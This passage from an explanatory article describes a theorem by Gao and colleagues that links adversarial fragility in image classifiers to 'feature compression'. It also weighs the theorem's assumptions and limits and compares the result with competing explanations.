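Two such images are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest training image tolerates any change up to about half that distance, which is 39 for d = 3,072. A linear network tolerates much less. Its score for one class has to be 0 on the d − 1 images of the other classes, so it can depend only on an image's component along the single direction perpendicular to all of those. The class's own image has a length of about 55, but its component along that direction is typically only about 1. By the construction in the proof, a change with a length of about 2 is enough to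 switch the label, however large d is. Gao and colleagues call this reliance on a small part of the available evidence feature compression.

The theorem depends heavily on having as many images as dimensions. With only ten random images in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of each image's length would be perpendicular to the other nine, and a network could use all of that perpendicular part. Photographs are also very different from independent random numbers, and real classes contain thousands of similar images. Further theorems, under other assumptions, cover deeper and non-linear networks and much larger training sets. The team also reports a good match with trained networks, including some for ImageNet. Still, "the root cause" is a much broader claim than the proofs support.

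Gao and colleagues use their result against two of the other explanations. The linear account relies on the fact that networks withstand larger random changes than directed ones, but they argue that this gap can't be what makes networks special, because every classifier has it, including the best possible one. They also suspect that non-robust features are often fragments of robust ones. If so, a robust classifier would need to combine them with the rest of the evidence, and deleting them from the training set would be a mistake. In support, they cite a 2023 study in which networks trained on supposedly robust features remained highly fragile under stronger attacks.

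In their simplest example, the direction of attack depends only on the training images, so every linear network that fits those images would share the same adversarial examples. This doesn't explain why attacks also transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images.

The network and the nearest-image classifier divide the same space among the same d labels, so their class regions have the same average volume. The network's regions are fragile because they are thin near the training images, not because they are smaller on average.
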